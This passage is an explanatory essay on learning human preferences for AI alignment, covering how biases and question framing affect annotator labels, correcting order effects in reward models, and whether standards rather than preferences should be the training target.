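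Asking people which of their choices were mistakes supplies some of the missing information. But their answers are also behaviour that has to be interpreted, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. Some people also stand by their inconsistencies, as two of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did. Armstrong and Mindermann do not consider the task hopeless, because people routinely agree about each other's values and lapses. People must therefore share assumptions, and a few of these might be enough for a machine to infer the rest.

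### Modelling known biases

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman build such assumptions into an algorithm in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). They consider false beliefs and one well-studied bias, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. In their model, the value of a reward d days away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. If k is 1, $100 today feels better than $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But $110 in 31 days feels better than $100 in 30 days, because they feel like $3.44 and $3.23. On day 30, the person will prefer the $100.

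One test of the algorithm used a simulated person, Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. An algorithm that treats every departure from the best plan as random error would infer that Alice likes donuts or makes erratic choices. The new algorithm also allows for the possibility that she prefers the cafe but gives in to temptation at close range. In a set of three outings, the person ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once. The algorithm still gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, while a version that didn't model this bias inferred a preference for donuts.

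A probability of 0.59 is not much better than even, and it rises if the algorithm's prior treats random errors as rare. The researchers also showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe, then asked them to explain similar paths. People rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. This shows that the algorithm's assumptions about temptation match ordinary ones, which is the kind of support Armstrong and Mindermann's result allows.

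A developer can treat screen order in the same way. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.40 in log-odds, and coming first adds 1.00. A wins 80% of comparisons when it comes first and 35% when it comes second. The average is 58%, so a reward model trained on the pooled labels learns a gap of only 0.32. If the developer adds a term for order during training, the model can learn the two effects separately, and the developer can drop the order term when scoring answers. The developer can estimate the size of the order effect from the data, but has to judge independently that it is an error.

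Specifying biases in advance works best for those that researchers have already measured and that almost everyone regards as mistakes. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that a list of known biases is limited by current psychology, and that omitting a bias leads to wrong conclusions about what people value. Learning the biases from data along with the preferences brings back the problem of telling the two apart. The paper suggests narrowing the possibilities by assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention, so that many apparent biases are reasonable shortcuts. This assumption is also normative, but it covers many biases at once.

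### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue, more basically, that developers should not treat preferences as the target, even after correcting them for bias. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, and a single number represents neither. Some values may have no common scale, so a person may lack a settled preference between two options without being indifferent, as with the two answers about sleep. Preferences also change over time and between contexts, so it is unclear what it would mean for a general-purpose assistant to match them.

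They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role and agreed on by the people affected. For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies the argument to labels. On this reading, an annotator who picks one of two answers is judging which better meets some standard in that setting, not expressing the eventual user's preference. The paper adds that the training signal is fixed when the developer collects the labels, while users and their circumstances keep changing.

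When the wording of a question changes an annotator's verdict, the effect is not an error if the wording tells the annotator which standard to apply. Anthropic's annotators, for example, could choose the same answer as the more helpful in one dataset and the more harmful in another. Those labels would conflict if both recorded a single overall preference, but they are compatible as judgements by two standards. A change that affects the verdict while the standard stays the same, such as swapping the order of the answers, still produces an error.

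Defenders of preferences could reply that judgements by a standard come from the same annotators and have the same weaknesses, so the proposal does not remove framing effects. This is true, although a named standard gives the developer something to check the labels against. They could also reply that people will disagree about the standards, and that combining their views raises the old problems of combining preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour rules based on agreement, under which a standard must be acceptable to the different parties, even if it would bring a large total benefit. That changes how people settle the disagreement, but someone must still decide who takes part and what happens when they cannot agree.

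The most serious worry is paternalism. A user may want a blunt, one-sided answer that falls short of somebody else's ideal of a good assistant. Bernheim's defence of choice applies here, because a standard can be used to overrule people in a way their own choices cannot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. They describe their paper as a broad review that does not argue decisively for any one thesis. Their most usable suggestion for reward models is to name the standard in the question and in the model's input. Pitis and colleagues found that existing models benefit from such context, but the models do not take full account of it, so a developer may need to train them further.

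### Instructions, evidence or votes

The right way to treat a context effect also depends on why a developer asks annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, and the two-wording example has a different solution under each.

If labels extend the designers' judgement, the designers' intentions determine which context effects a reward model should copy. The designers can decide which of two wordings expresses what they meant, discard the labels from the other and overrule any labels they think are wrong. The InstructGPT researchers took roughly this view when they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they favoured annotators who agreed with them. On this view, a context effect is worth copying if the designers would have written it into the instructions, and an effect they would not endorse is an error even if every annotator shares it.

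If labels are evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, the wording of the question cannot change the correct answer. When two wordings produce majorities for different answers, at least one majority must be wrong, and the developer should look for better-informed annotators or correct the bias. Labels can also be evidence about what a community thinks, which may really change with the setting. For example, people may find a joke offensive at work but not among friends. The developer should then include the setting in the model's input, and Coyne recommends keeping the percentage of people who object instead of reducing it to a yes or no.

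If annotators have authority to decide, their labels are votes, and the developer has much less freedom to correct them. Horter and colleagues' method reduces the weight of labels that an AI judge flags as biased, which would mean counting some people's votes for less. Bernheim and Rangel's refusal to overrule choices fits this reading best. The developer has to deal with framing before the vote by agreeing on a fair wording and giving everyone the same options. Coyne adds that annotators can claim this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be guided by them. Few paid crowdworkers meet those conditions.

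Coyne warns that a company could mix these roles by describing its annotators as independent experts or public representatives while keeping control of the results, which would make it look less responsible for harm than it is. A company would do this if it presented its labels as the public's verdict after removing the ones it considered irrational.

Coyne therefore recommends separate labelling processes for separate qualities. Designers could settle an assistant's tone, people with relevant knowledge could judge medical accuracy, a sample of the community could report what it finds offensive, and a representative panel could decide whether the assistant should take sides on a political controversy. Each process would treat context differently, so an effect of wording that counts as an error in a medical label might be worth recording in a label about offence. The developer would still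 have to weigh the scores against one another, and Coyne points out that the weights would also have to be set by designers, by evidence or by a vote.
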